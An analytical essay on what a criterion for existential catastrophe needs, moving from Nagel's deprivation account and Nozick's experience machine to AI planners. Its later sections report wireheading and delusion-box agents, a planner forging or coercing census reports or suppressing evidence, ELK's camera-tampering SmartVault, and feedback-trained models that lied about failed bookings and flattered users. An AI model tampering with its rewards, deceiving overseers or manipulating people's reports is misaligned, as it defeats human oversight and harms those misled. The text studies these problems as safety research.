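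Nagel explains the badness of death in the same way. He argues that death is bad because it deprives a person of the life they would otherwise have had, even though being dead has no unpleasant features. His best-known example is an intelligent adult whom a brain injury reduces to the mental condition of a contented infant. A custodian meets all his remaining desires, and he is free from care. Most people would call this a severe misfortune for the man himself, although he does not mind it and nobody pities a three-month-old baby in the same condition. Nagel concludes that we have to consider the person he was and the person he could be now. The misfortune is a contrast between what happened and what could have happened, so we cannot find it by examining only the man's present state.

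If everyone had the injury and machines were the custodians, most of the rules above would not count this fifth future as a catastrophe. Ten billion people might each score 8 for comfort. The average and the total would both be higher than in A, there would be twice as many good lives as the minimum requires, and nobody could judge that anything was wrong.

A criterion limited to experience leaves out the life a person would otherwise have had, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. Hilda dies painlessly at 25. In one version, she would otherwise have had 25 good years followed by five of suffering. In another, she would have had 25 bad years followed by five that were somewhat better. On the comparative view, an event is bad for a person if it makes her life as a whole worse than it would otherwise have been, so dying at 25 is bad for Hilda in the first version and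 good for her in the second. But everything she actually experiences can be the same in both, and then no rule that considers only her experiences can distinguish them, even with a perfect record of those experiences.

The same thing can happen to a whole species. Suppose that everyone dies painlessly tonight, and that otherwise future A would have followed. In a second case, everyone dies in the same way, but a few hours before an unstoppable disaster would have killed them all in agony. Someone could reasonably call the first extinction a catastrophe and the second a mercy, even though people's experiences are identical in both cases as long as nobody knew about the disaster.

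Critics of the comparative view ask when death harms its victim. If all that matters is the good experiences she misses, it can't harm her before she dies. For it to harm her afterwards, she would seem to need a welfare level while dead, lower than the one she would have had alive. According to the encyclopedia, the dead probably have no welfare level, not even zero. A creature at zero could fare well or badly but does neither, whereas a corpse, like a bag of concrete, can't fare well or badly at all. The same problem makes B's average undefined.

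Some defenders answer that death is bad for a person without being bad at any particular time. They compare two whole lives, and that comparison is no more true on one date than on another. A criterion for humanity could likewise compare whole histories. A rule applied to the state of the world year by year could not do this, because no one is worse off in any year after the extinction.

### People who are never born

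Deprivation explains what is bad about B for the ten billion people who die, but it doesn't apply to the descendants they would have had. Nagel observes that Beethoven's childlessness may have been sad for Beethoven or for the world, but it was no misfortune for the children he never had. The descendants in B likewise never exist, so there is nobody to suffer the loss.

This greatly affects the size of the loss. If ten billion people die with an average of 40 good years ahead of them, they lose 400 billion years of life. If humanity would otherwise have continued at the same size for a million years, the total loss is ten million billion years, 25,000 times as much. Total views, which add up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, count the larger figure. According to Greaves, such a view leads quite naturally to the claim that premature extinction is enormously bad. She finds it less clear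 what follows from person-affecting views, on which, roughly, a future can be worse only if it is worse for somebody.

A case from the philosopher Jonathan Glover separates the two kinds of loss. Roberts (2025) puts numbers on it in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*. Everyone alive can take a pill that gives them the best possible life and makes them infertile. Without the pill, existing people have lives at welfare level 8, and a great many later people have lives at level 10. With it, existing people have lives at level 10 and nobody comes after them. No one dies early in either case. The pill is better under any rule based on average experience, and much worse under one based on total experience.

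Jeff McMahan, whose position Roberts examines, thinks that extinction is the worst of all practically possible outcomes, and that the people who would have lived matter for their own sakes. Roberts agrees that they matter, but denies that his conclusion follows. In her view, a person's loss can count against a future only if that person exists in it at some time. If a driver hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian's loss counts because the pedestrian exists. Never being born is also a loss, but it does not make a future worse, because the person never exists in that future.

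McMahan's reply starts from the view, which almost everyone shares, that it is wrong to create a child whose life would be nothing but suffering. If that child's interests count before it exists, then it seems that a happy child's interests should count too, which gives us a reason to create it. Roberts answers that the miserable child exists in the future where it suffers, while the happy child does not exist in the future where it misses out. Their central disagreement is whether this difference justifies treating the cases differently, and a better description of anyone's experience could not settle it.

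Roberts's rule resembles an experience-based criterion in considering only people who exist in the future under evaluation, but its results are quite different. The ten billion people who die in their sleep exist in that future, and the years they lose count against it. On her view, killing everyone painlessly is therefore a very great harm, while the pill may make things no worse.

Contractualists reach a similar position for different reasons. They hold, roughly, that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2020) considers four possible objections to extinction: it prevents millions of births, it ends rational life and civilisation, it causes existing people pain or death, and it traumatises them psychologically. Contractualism admits only the last two. Death counts as an objection even when it is painless,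 so this view also covers B.

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns and Johann Frick have both argued that the absence of future people does not make extinction wrong. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, point out that both arguments depend on an assumption about merely possible people. This dispute is unresolved, but killing everyone painlessly is wrong even on the views that give merely possible people no weight. An experience-based criterion that counts only suffering is more permissive than any of these views.

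### What a comparison adds

The natural repair is to compare each future with the one that would otherwise have happened. If w* is that alternative, the criterion becomes

K(w) = g(e(w), e(w*)).

If the criterion compares the total value of human experience with what it would otherwise have been, it counts painless extinction as a catastrophe whenever the alternative was good. It can also distinguish this from extinction that spares people a bad future. Greaves's definition uses painless extinction as its baseline, so painless extinction automatically counts as a total loss if the future would have been worth having.

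The new criterion is still about human experience, but it is no longer a function of e(w). It classifies the catastrophe and the mercy differently even though they have the same e(w), which an experience-based criterion cannot do. The difference comes entirely from e(w*), which describes experiences that nobody in w has. The programmers could instead keep the original form by writing A's total of 70 billion into the rule as a fixed number. But that number would still be an estimate of a future that nobody in B lives to see, and it would be wrong as soon as A was no longer what would otherwise have happened.

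The comparison also loses part of the appeal of using experience, because any new theory of physics has to account for what people observe, but nobody ever observes w*. A planning machine may well have a detailed prediction of w*, since it has to compare plans, but that prediction can be checked only against the rest of the machine's model.

Choosing w* is also a problem. Not being a genius makes most people's lives worse than they could have been, but it seems odd to say that it harms them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a serious worry for the comparative view. The same problem arises on a larger scale when we compare futures. If w* is a galaxy with a trillion people at welfare level 10, then A, a flourishing world of ten billion people, has lost more than 99% of the possible total and counts as a catastrophe.

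Nagel thinks we have to set some limit on how remote a possibility can be if missing it is to count as a misfortune. He contrasts Keats, who died in his twenties, with Tolstoy, who died at 82. Keats clearly lost more, but that does not mean Tolstoy's loss was insignificant. The word "premature" in definitions of extinction sets a similar limit, since it implies some idea of how long humanity could have lasted. Nagel reaches no firm answer for individuals, and for civilisations we have no normal lifespan to use as a guide.

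### Beliefs and bad news

A criterion based on people's beliefs would also miss extinction. People can have beliefs about things they never experience, so a citizen of D can believe that humanity has lost a great future, and a rule could flag any event that makes people's expectations collapse. But extinction leaves nobody whose expectations could collapse.

It would also miss *Secret lock-in*, where people outside the dictatorship's inner circle may never learn that it is permanent and so never lose hope. Life under the regime is grim, so an experience-based rule that flags averages below 4 will catch it if most people score 3. But people's false hope that the regime will end makes a hard life easier to bear. If that hope raises the average to 4.5, this rule will miss the regime too.

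A belief-based rule would flag the discovery of the lock-in and not the takeover, so a planner that followed it would have a reason to suppress the evidence. Greaves defends definitions with this feature by noting that it may not distort anyone's priorities, because we plausibly cannot make the bad discovery less likely without also making good news about the regime less likely. That is more reassuring about people who are deciding what to investigate than about a machine that can decide what other people find out.

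People's expectations for the future can also fall sharply when nothing has gone wrong. Greaves mentions someone who becomes far more pessimistic about humanity after a bad day, or because of a tingle in the little finger. Neither event is an existential catastrophe. Requiring beliefs to follow the evidence rules out the tingling finger case, but not accurate bad news. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the example of learning that the universe is much smaller than we thought. Suppose people expected the future to be worth 100, almost all of it from settling distant galaxies, and a new measurement shows that those galaxies are out of reach. The expected value falls to 4, a loss of 96%, so a rule with a 90% threshold counts the measurement as an existential catastrophe.

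Greaves's use of counterfactual imaging avoids this result, since measuring the universe does not make it smaller. But imaging requires information about what causes what, which a record of people's beliefs does not contain. It also has trouble with events that are already common knowledge. If everyone knows that a permanent dictatorship took over in 2010, the takeover is already part of the evidence for someone evaluating it in 2023. Imaging on it changes nothing, so relative to 2023 the takeover is not a catastrophe. Greaves suggests using the probabilities from before the takeover, which makes the verdict depend on the date chosen.

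Carlsmith also raises the difficulty of deciding whose beliefs to use. If a catastrophe is just a large fall in someone's own expectations, then being unsure whether an event is a catastrophe means being unsure about one's own state of mind. He expects that a definition would need a fixed standard, such as what the person would believe after thinking about the question for six months. That standard is sensible for a researcher, but in most futures nobody will have spent the six months, so the machine would have to predict what they would have concluded.

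## Manipulated reports: when people say all is well and it is not

A report-based criterion, which looks only at r(w), has practical appeal because survey answers come in a fixed format, so a planner can predict them much as it predicts a camera image. Suppose a yearly census asks everyone to rate their life from 0 to 10, and the criterion requires at least five billion answers of 4 or more. This rule flags painless extinction, as does the same minimum applied to experiences. It also flags the dictatorship in future D, as long as the people there report their true score of 3.

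If people in D write 7, their census is the same as the one in flourishing future A, so the rule has to pass both futures. At least five things could produce those sevens, and they interfere at different points between the facts and the reports.

The regime's statisticians could forge the records, replacing each 3 with a 7 after the forms come in. People would still judge their experiences correctly and answer truthfully, but the file would not match their answers. We could fix this by defining r(w) as what people say rather than what the file contains. But the planner would then have to identify speech in its model of the world, and we chose to use reports because they have a fixed format.

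Coercion keeps people from saying what they think, as it did for the earthquake survivors who were afraid to complain. A secret ballot helps only if people believe it is secret. An experience-based criterion gives the right answer despite forgery or coercion, because life in D is still at 3 and the fear probably lowers it further.

Persuasion acts earlier, by changing what people believe about the facts. Suppose the water supply is slowly poisoning a city, and the health ministry convinces everyone that headaches and exhaustion are a normal part of getting older. The citizens answer the census sincerely. A rule based on how each moment feels would still count the headaches, but a rule based on how people rate their lives on reflection might not.

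Adaptation can make reports misleading even when nobody lies. People who have been poor or powerless for a long time may expect less, and then give the same experiences a higher score.

The last way to produce favourable reports is to alter the brain. If everyone in D received an implant that made forced labour feel pleasant, they would feel good, believe that their lives were good, and say so. The implant would change only how the labour felt, but this future would also pass an experience-based criterion. A different implant could suppress complaints without reducing the pain, and the census results would be the same for both implants.

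### Adapting to deprivation

The social theorist Jon Elster named one form of adaptation after the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that, in Elster's account, this change happens unconsciously, in response to the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. Elster used the fable to argue against utilitarianism. If all that matters is whether wants are satisfied, keeping the fox from the grapes does him no harm, because he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them because he expected never to get them, so his indifference is a poor justification for keeping them from him.

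Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum have a somewhat different worry. *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*, an article about young people who turned down higher education, describes their concern as self-abnegation and contrasts it with Elster's interest in sour grapes and after-the-fact rationalisation. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) argues that some of people's actual preferences are a bad basis for social policy. One of the women she describes, Jayamma, supported her children by her own labour and did all the housework while her husband spent his earnings on himself. Jayamma thought this was simply how things were, so she didn't protest or see it as wrong, and she would have reported no complaint on a census form.

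These accounts can disagree about who has a distorted preference. Elster's notion describes only a process, with no standard of well-being, so it covers a rich man who stops wanting a title he failed to get. It may not cover someone who has never imagined a better life and so never had to give up wanting one, although that case is more worrying. Adaptation can also be sensible, as when a retired athlete stops wanting to win races. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, observes that few writers would entirely reject the moral significance of adapted preferences.

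A criterion can distinguish the athlete from Jayamma only by using information that their reports don't contain. It could use the history of the preference, as one proposed repair does, or a standard for a decent life. Nussbaum offers such a standard in her list of central human capabilities, and the approach she and Sen developed considers what people have reason to value as well as what they do value. That fits Jayamma's case well, but "reason to value" is as evaluative as "desirable", so the criterion would no longer be descriptive.

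Adaptation is a particular problem for permanent catastrophes. The first generation under the dictatorship remembers something better, but their great-grandchildren have nothing to compare it with, so their census scores might well rise over the decades even if the regime treats them the same.

### Why a planner would find these futures

A planner that searches possible futures for ones in which people report that all is well can get those reports by changing people's lives or by changing what they report. A census might still be a good guide if errors arose only by accident, but the planner's search can select for false reports too.

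Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give a simple notation for this. Let s be the state of the world, and let u* be the true utility function, which gives the real value of each state. A judge observes the state and issues an inner reward,

ř = u*(s).

The agent never receives ř. It receives the observed reward,

r = d_s(ř),

where d_s is a distortion function. Normally d_s is the identity function, which leaves the reward unchanged. But d_s is part of the state of the world, so the agent's actions can alter it. In their running example, a chess program gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If it modifies its sensor to show 1 whatever happens, d_s becomes a constant function and the result of the game no longer affects r. This is called wireheading, after a 1954 experiment in which a rat pressed a bar to send current into the reward centre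 of its own brain.

For the census, ř is the score that a person's life deserves and r is the score on the form. Suppose that reforming D has an 80% chance of raising lives from 3 to 7 and otherwise leaves them at 3. If people fill in the forms honestly, the expected score is 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 3 = 6.2. A second plan, which makes every form read 10, gets a score of 10. A planner that maximises r will choose the second plan even if the reforms cost nothing.

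A criterion for catastrophe only sets a threshold, so a planner that uses one doesn't need the highest score, but it may still have reason to manipulate reports. If changing the forms and reforming a world government are both likely enough to meet the threshold, the planner will choose between them on other grounds, such as effort or speed, and changing the forms is probably much easier.

Everitt and Hutter tested the incentive in a toy simulation with 20 states, each combining one of five conditions of the world with one of four distortions of the reward. One distortion left the reward unchanged, one reversed its sign, one always gave the minimum of −3, and one always gave the maximum of 3. The agent that maximised observed reward always picked a state with the distortion that gave the maximum.

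An agent that treats rewards only as evidence of what people value can still tamper with that evidence. In another of their examples, an agent thinks it two-thirds likely that losing at chess is worth −1 and one-third likely that it is worth 1. A neutral position is worth 0 either way. If the agent loses on purpose and fixes its sensor at 1, the evidence then shows that losing was the goal all along, so the agent expects a value of 1. Similarly, a planner could make people in D say that they had always wanted a dictatorship.

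Their solution is to forbid any action after which the rewards the agent predicts would differ from those implied by its current beliefs about the true utility function. Losing on purpose is then worth ⅔ × (−1) + ⅓ × 1 = −⅓, so the agent prefers the neutral position. They prove that the constraint removes the incentive to wirehead when the agent takes a single action and receives a single reward. The proof also requires a suitable set of starting beliefs about what people might value, and they leave open how to specify those reliably.

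### The delusion box

Everitt and Hutter took their distortion function from a 2011 paper. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagine a "delusion box" between an agent and its environment. At each time t, the environment produces an observation oᵉ_t, and the agent receives

o_t = d(a_t, oᵉ_t).

Part of the action a_t is a program for the box, and the rest acts on the world. At first, the box passes every observation through unchanged. Ring and Orseau ask which of four idealised agents, all with unlimited computing power, would reprogram it.

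| Agent | What gives it utility | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward contained in each observation | Yes, to set the reward to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show its goal achieved, preferably soon | Yes, if faking them is quicker than producing them |
| Prediction-seeking | Correctly predicting its next observation | Yes, to feed itself a predictable sequence |
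| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible environments | Not consistently, because the box hides the world it wants to learn about |

Suppose the first agent assigns probability P to the box existing and expects an average reward of r̄ without using it, where the maximum is 1. Using the box is worth more than P, and leaving it alone is worth less than P × r̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would get the maximum reward in worlds that have no box. Using the box is therefore the better choice once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). For example, an agent that normally gets half the maximum reward will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that there is one.

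The exception offers little reassurance, because a knowledge-seeking agent seeks surprising observations of the real world whether or not people flourish there, and it could learn as much from a famine as from a good harvest.

Ring and Orseau also consider an environment that can rewrite the agent's code. In that case, under some simplifying assumptions, a reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box has the same best strategy as an agent that cares only about its own survival. The box supplies the reward, so the only remaining danger is that something will stop the agent from using it. By analogy, a planner that had arranged for a permanent supply of sevens might still have a reason to act, because honest statisticians could cut it off.

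In the original paper, the agent deceives only itself. When a planner judges outcomes by people's reports, the delusion box can be anywhere between the facts and the recorded report, including inside people's heads. Forgery, threats, propaganda and implants are all different choices of d, the function that alters what the planner observes.

### Computing utility from a model

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed that an agent should infer a model of its environment from its observations, then calculate utility from the model. If a chess program of this kind considers tampering with its sensor, it predicts that the sensor will read 1 but the game will be lost, and it calculates utility from the lost game. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) compares this to his own reason for not becoming a meth addict. He predicts from his model of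 the world that, as an addict, he would stop valuing his health and his relations with his wife, which he values now.

In the notation above, the agent maximises the expected value of u(s) without using the observed reward r. But the distortion d_s is part of s, so, as Everitt and Hutter point out, a function of the state can still reward wireheading. Their example is u(s) = d_s(u′(s)), where u′ generates the inner reward. A report-based criterion has the same form, because what people write on a census is part of the state of the world. A planner with a perfect model and no tendency to fool itself could still drug everyone into writing 10, since it would correctly predict what they would write.

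To rule this out, the utility function has to depend only on the parts of the state other than the distortion. Here, that means it has to depend on people's lives rather than their descriptions of them, and someone then has to identify which parts of the planner's model represent those lives.

Hibbard accepts that his method needs an accurate model. An agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot itself while trying to dry its hair, and he regards such failures as a simpler problem than wireheading. But even an accurate model can be unreadable. Everitt and Hutter note that the designers have to write the utility function in terms of the agent's internal states, which may be opaque to them if the agent is a neural network. Hibbard's method therefore brings back the translation problem from Arbital's diamond example, which relying on people's reports had seemed to avoid.

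### The SmartVault

Perhaps the machine could do the translating. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, explore this with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which protects a diamond from thieves. An AI operates the building's many moving parts. It predicts what the security camera would show after each possible sequence of actions it considers. People rate the predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and the AI carries out the actions whose predicted video the second model rates highest.

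Some of these plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it shows a diamond on an empty pedestal, and the video would look perfect. More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on them, because a more capable AI could find plans that fool those as well. They also think it is dangerous to race against an AI that is searching for good-looking videos.

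To predict that a camera will show a diamond after someone has tampered with the camera, the AI must in some sense have worked out that the tampering will happen. People would prefer to ask the AI what it has worked out, so they add a *reporter*, an extra component that can access the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train the reporter on simple cases in which they are sure of the answer, and hope that it will also answer truthfully in cases they can't follow.

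A *direct translator* converts what the predictor's model records into human terms. Suppose the model records what is at each point in space, while a human thinks in terms of "in the vault", "in the robber's pack" and "out of the country". The direct translator looks up the diamond's coordinates and picks the matching phrase. A *human simulator* uses the actions and the predicted video instead of the coordinates. It works out what a person who saw them would believe and gives that as its answer. If the camera shows a diamond and nothing looks suspicious, it answers that the diamond is there.

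Training on human answers can separate these two reporters only with videos on which they disagree. Both give the correct answer whenever people label a video correctly. They disagree when people are fooled, but then the label is wrong and matches the human simulator's answer. If people label 10,000 videos and make ten mistakes, the direct translator is marked wrong ten times and the human simulator is never marked wrong. Another million labels from the same people would not change this. Even if nobody made a mistake, the two reporters would only score equally.

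This doesn't prove that training would produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that translating what the predictor already knows is the most natural way to answer. But they want a method that works even in the worst case they can think of. They also consider richer training data and ways of penalising the human simulator, and describe how each could fail.

The question about the diamond can be replaced with one about whether the people in some future are all right. A human simulator would give the answer that a person would reach from the visible evidence. If that evidence is a census full of sevens, any manipulation that corrupts the census can also mislead this reporter. A direct translator could reveal the forged forms or the threats, but it is less clear what it should say about the implants. Christiano and colleagues chose the diamond's location partly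 because the question is not "philosophically fraught", unlike the question of whether a person with an implant is all right. A direct translator could describe exactly what the implant does, but people would still have to decide whether that was a catastrophe.

### Models trained on approval

Developers already train AI models on people's ratings. These ratings cover conversations rather than whole lives, so they are only a small-scale analogue of a census, but they provide measurements. Much of the research is on *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users when it should be accurate.

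In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with prior safety training, to get thumbs-up ratings from simulated users. In one of their four settings, the model tried to book a ticket for a user, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when they heard about the error, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. In the other settings, it encouraged drug use and violence, left out the risks of harmful choices, and agreed with extreme political views. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

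In the therapy setting, the team then made only 2% of users willing to reward harmful advice. The model learned to recognise those users from descriptions of their character and gave them harmful advice, while treating the others properly. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. If a planner manipulated census answers in the same way, the harm would fall on the people whose answers were easiest to change, and an average might barely reflect it.

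The attempted fixes had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when it made up three-quarters of the training material. Using a second AI to remove bad conversations from the training data stopped the lies about bookings, but the model then did more to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect. The main limitation is that other language models played the users and produced the feedback, so the experiments show how training on such ratings affects a model but not how many real people would give them.

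In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*). Among other changes, the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

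Before the release, automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. The company went with the users' response and later called this the wrong decision. The useful evidence came from the testers, whose job was to judge the model by a standard other than whether they liked it.

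Experiments with real participants show a similar preference, within limits. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality in each of two studies, and placed more trust in the competence and integrity of the model that gave them. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) found that trust rose as answers moved from critical to mildly supportive, but fell when the flattery became heavy. People do notice crude manipulation, but a planner that knows how much they will accept could stay within that limit.

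Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions: one put accuracy first, one added nothing special, and two made the model sycophantic to different degrees. They tested how well each version kept to correct answers when a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong one. The accurate version finished with 81.9% of its answers right, the ordinary version with 59.6%, and the most sycophantic with 8.7%. On neutral questions without pressure, all four did about equally well. Then 200 people each discussed topics such as the four-day week with one version. On a five-point scale, the accurate version averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic, and it also scored lowest for satisfaction.

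A developer who chose among these four versions by satisfaction alone would reject the one that best resisted pressure. But the results don't show that people knowingly prefer falsehoods. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, and the accurate version may have lost points for its tone. The two sycophantic versions also did no better than the ordinary one.

In the largest study so far, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched real conversations with Anthropic's model Claude for ones that could lead people to form false beliefs, hand over their value judgements, or act against their own values. They call this disempowerment potential. Severe cases were rare in a sample of 1.5 million conversations, and the most common kind, involving false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand. The team also analysed more than 500,000 interactions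 that users had chosen to rate between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation.

The study is observational, so we can't learn from it how the same users would have rated a better answer, and people who leave ratings may not be typical. The team also tested a preference model, an AI trained to predict which answers people will prefer, on 360 artificial prompts chosen to elicit disempowering answers. Selecting the answers it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering answers were. That is better than the user ratings would suggest, but the preference model did not correct the problem.

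Sharma and colleagues looked separately at conversations with signs that the harm had actually happened. People who had acted on the AI's words against their own values, for example by sending a message it had drafted, often expressed regret, and their conversations had far fewer thumbs-up ratings than average. Conversations in which people had come to believe something false had more thumbs-up ratings than average. In the larger sample, some users who had adopted false beliefs ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most gave no sign of regret. Their approval was probably sincere, because they were judging the conversation by the beliefs it had given them.

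## Experience machines: good experiences with nothing behind them

Forgery, threats and propaganda all produce reports that make people's lives sound better than they are. But people may also say sincerely that all is well, and have experiences as good as they claim, while something important is missing. In *The Experience Machine*, a short passage from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) imagined a device that gives a person any experiences they want. You float in a tank while neuropsychologists stimulate your brain so that you think and feel you are writing a great novel or making a friend. You choose the experiences from a large library, and every two years you come out for a few minutes or hours to choose more. While you are in the tank, you don't know you are there. Nozick asked whether you should plug in for life.

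In future A, ten billion people flourish and score 7 out of 10. In future M, ten billion people float in separate tanks, plugged into experience machines, and have exactly the same experiences as the people in A. When someone in A cures malaria, someone in M has the experience of curing it. Then e(M) = e(A), so the two futures get the same verdict under every experience-based criterion. (A report-based criterion would first need a rule for people who believe they are speaking but make no sound.) M is a loophole only if it is a catastrophe, which requires that M lack most of what makes A valuable.

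### Nozick's argument

Feldman (2011), in *What we learn from the experience machine*, compares Nozick's passage to a Rorschach test, because different readers find different arguments in it. A simple reconstruction has two premises:

1. If nothing mattered to us except how our lives feel from the inside, we would have no reason to refuse the machine.
2. After thinking about it, we would refuse.

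It follows that something else matters to us. Nozick defends the first premise by removing the ordinary reasons for refusing to plug in. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside and look after them. Deciding may be distressing, but a few bad moments matter little compared with a lifetime of bliss.

He relies on the reader's reaction for the second premise, and he explains that reaction in three ways. We want to do certain things, and we want the experience of doing them only because we want to do them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, and he thinks that someone who has spent years in a tank is not brave or cowardly, kind or cruel. Finally, the machine limits us to a world that people made, and many of us hope for contact with something deeper.

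Other machines could supply some of what the experience machine lacks. A transformation machine would turn you into the sort of person you want to be, and a result machine would produce in the world whatever results you would have produced. Nozick finds these disturbing as well, because the machines would be living our lives for us. He suggests that perhaps we want to live our own lives in contact with reality.

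This conclusion is about what matters to us, and showing what is good for us takes a further step. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that most people value wealth, but someone who doesn't isn't necessarily making a mistake. It therefore treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation: many people care about reality for its own sake, and the best explanation might be that reality is worth caring about. This inference fails if something else better explains why people refuse the machine, which is why researchers began to run surveys.

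Nozick returned to the experience machine in *The Examined Life* (1989). In this version, you stay in the machine for the rest of your life and don't remember entering it. He also asked, more precisely, whether a life in the machine would be the best possible life, or tied for best. A prisoner facing torture might sensibly plug in even if the answer is no.

The later version adds a case that needs no technology. A man is proud of his art, his marriage and his children, but his critics and friends only pretend to admire his work, his partner is unfaithful and his children detest him. He never finds out. Few of us would want this life for our own children, however happy it felt. Nozick explains that the man is happy because he thinks he is loved. He wants that to be true, and the pleasure of believing it is no substitute. Nozick adds that a connection to reality is important whether or not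 we desire it, so the argument no longer depends on what most people want.

### Theories on which nothing is missing

According to *mental-state theories* of well-being, only a person's experiences and other conscious states directly affect how well their life goes for them. The best known is hedonism, which counts only pleasures and pains. Another version holds that a life goes well to the extent that the person believes they are getting what they want. On these theories, winning a Nobel Prize can improve a scientist's life only through its effects on her mind. If she falsely believed she had won, and the belief had the same effects, she would be just as well off.

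On such a theory, the people in M are exactly as well off as the people in A, and an experience-based criterion is right to treat the two futures alike. This position is consistent, but it implies that the deceived man's life goes as well for him as it would if his family really loved him.

A mental-state theory doesn't quite settle whether M is a catastrophe, because it covers only what is good for each person. Someone could accept it and still hold that a world with real science and real friendships is better. But many people attracted to such theories would find it odd to call a future catastrophic if it was no worse for anyone in it.

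The main rival theory, the desire theory, holds that a life goes well when the person's desires are actually satisfied. Most people want contact with reality, so the machine would frustrate that desire. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a minority would like to plug in, and for them the desire theory favours the machine. The theory would favour the machine for everybody if humanity came to want only good experiences.

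### What people choose

In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* from 2020, 77% of 1,642 philosophers answered that they would not enter the experience machine or leaned that way, and 13% answered that they would. A few philosophers have defended the minority view, including Vitrano and Cahn (2013), who argue in *Choosing the Experience Machine* that Nozick was mistaken and that people would have several sorts of reasons to choose the machine.

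Students react much as philosophers do. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave Nozick's 1974 scenario to 79 first-year students in marketing and philosophy classes, and 66 of them (84%) preferred reality. But many of their reasons had little to do with reality. About a third of those who refused rejected something the scenario stipulates, for example by worrying that the machine would malfunction. Some mentioned their responsibilities to other people, and 9% gave reasons such as that coming out every two years would be depressing.

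Training in philosophy doesn't seem to prevent such misreadings. Löhr (2018) reports in *The experience machine and the expertise defense* that, among those who chose reality, 46% of philosophers and 39% of other people either rejected part of the scenario or imagined something that wasn't in it.

Using a shorter version of the scenario, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that 71% of participants were against plugging in. They then replaced the machine with a pill, and the share in favour rose from 29% to 53%. The pill makes people feel wonderful but doesn't change what they perceive, so someone who takes it still sees real friends and does a real job. The rise may therefore mean that people dislike tanks and electrodes, or that they accept artificial pleasure as long as they keep the real world.

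People may also refuse to plug in because of *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) describes an experiment in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar, at random, for filling in a survey. Only about 10% accepted an offer to swap. Plugging in means swapping your whole life for an unfamiliar one, so the same bias could make people refuse even if they didn't care about reality.

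To test this, de Brigard (2010) reversed the scenario in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*. Students imagined learning that they had mistakenly been living in an experience machine all their lives, and then decided whether to unplug. Each version went to 24 students. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54% chose to unplug when told nothing about their real lives, 50% when told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and 13% when told they were really in a maximum security prison. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites only the 13% figure as evidence of status quo bias. This exaggerates the effect, because most people would avoid prison however little they cared about the status quo.

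The Monaco result is more telling, because half of these students turned down a life that was both real and glamorous. But there were only 24 of them, so the share in the wider population could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. De Brigard also didn't ask these students Nozick's original question, so the comparison has to rely on other people's surveys.

Another problem is that his scenario makes the machine the status quo, which biases people in its favour. Weijers tried to remove the bias in both directions with a story about a stranger called Boris. Boris has spent half his life in reality and half in an experience machine, without noticing the switches, and nearly all his most enjoyable experiences came from the machine. He now has to settle permanently in one or the other, and he won't remember choosing. Participants had to ignore the effects on his family and society, assume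 the machine works perfectly, and decide what was best for Boris. About 55% chose the machine, compared with 16% in Nozick's scenario.

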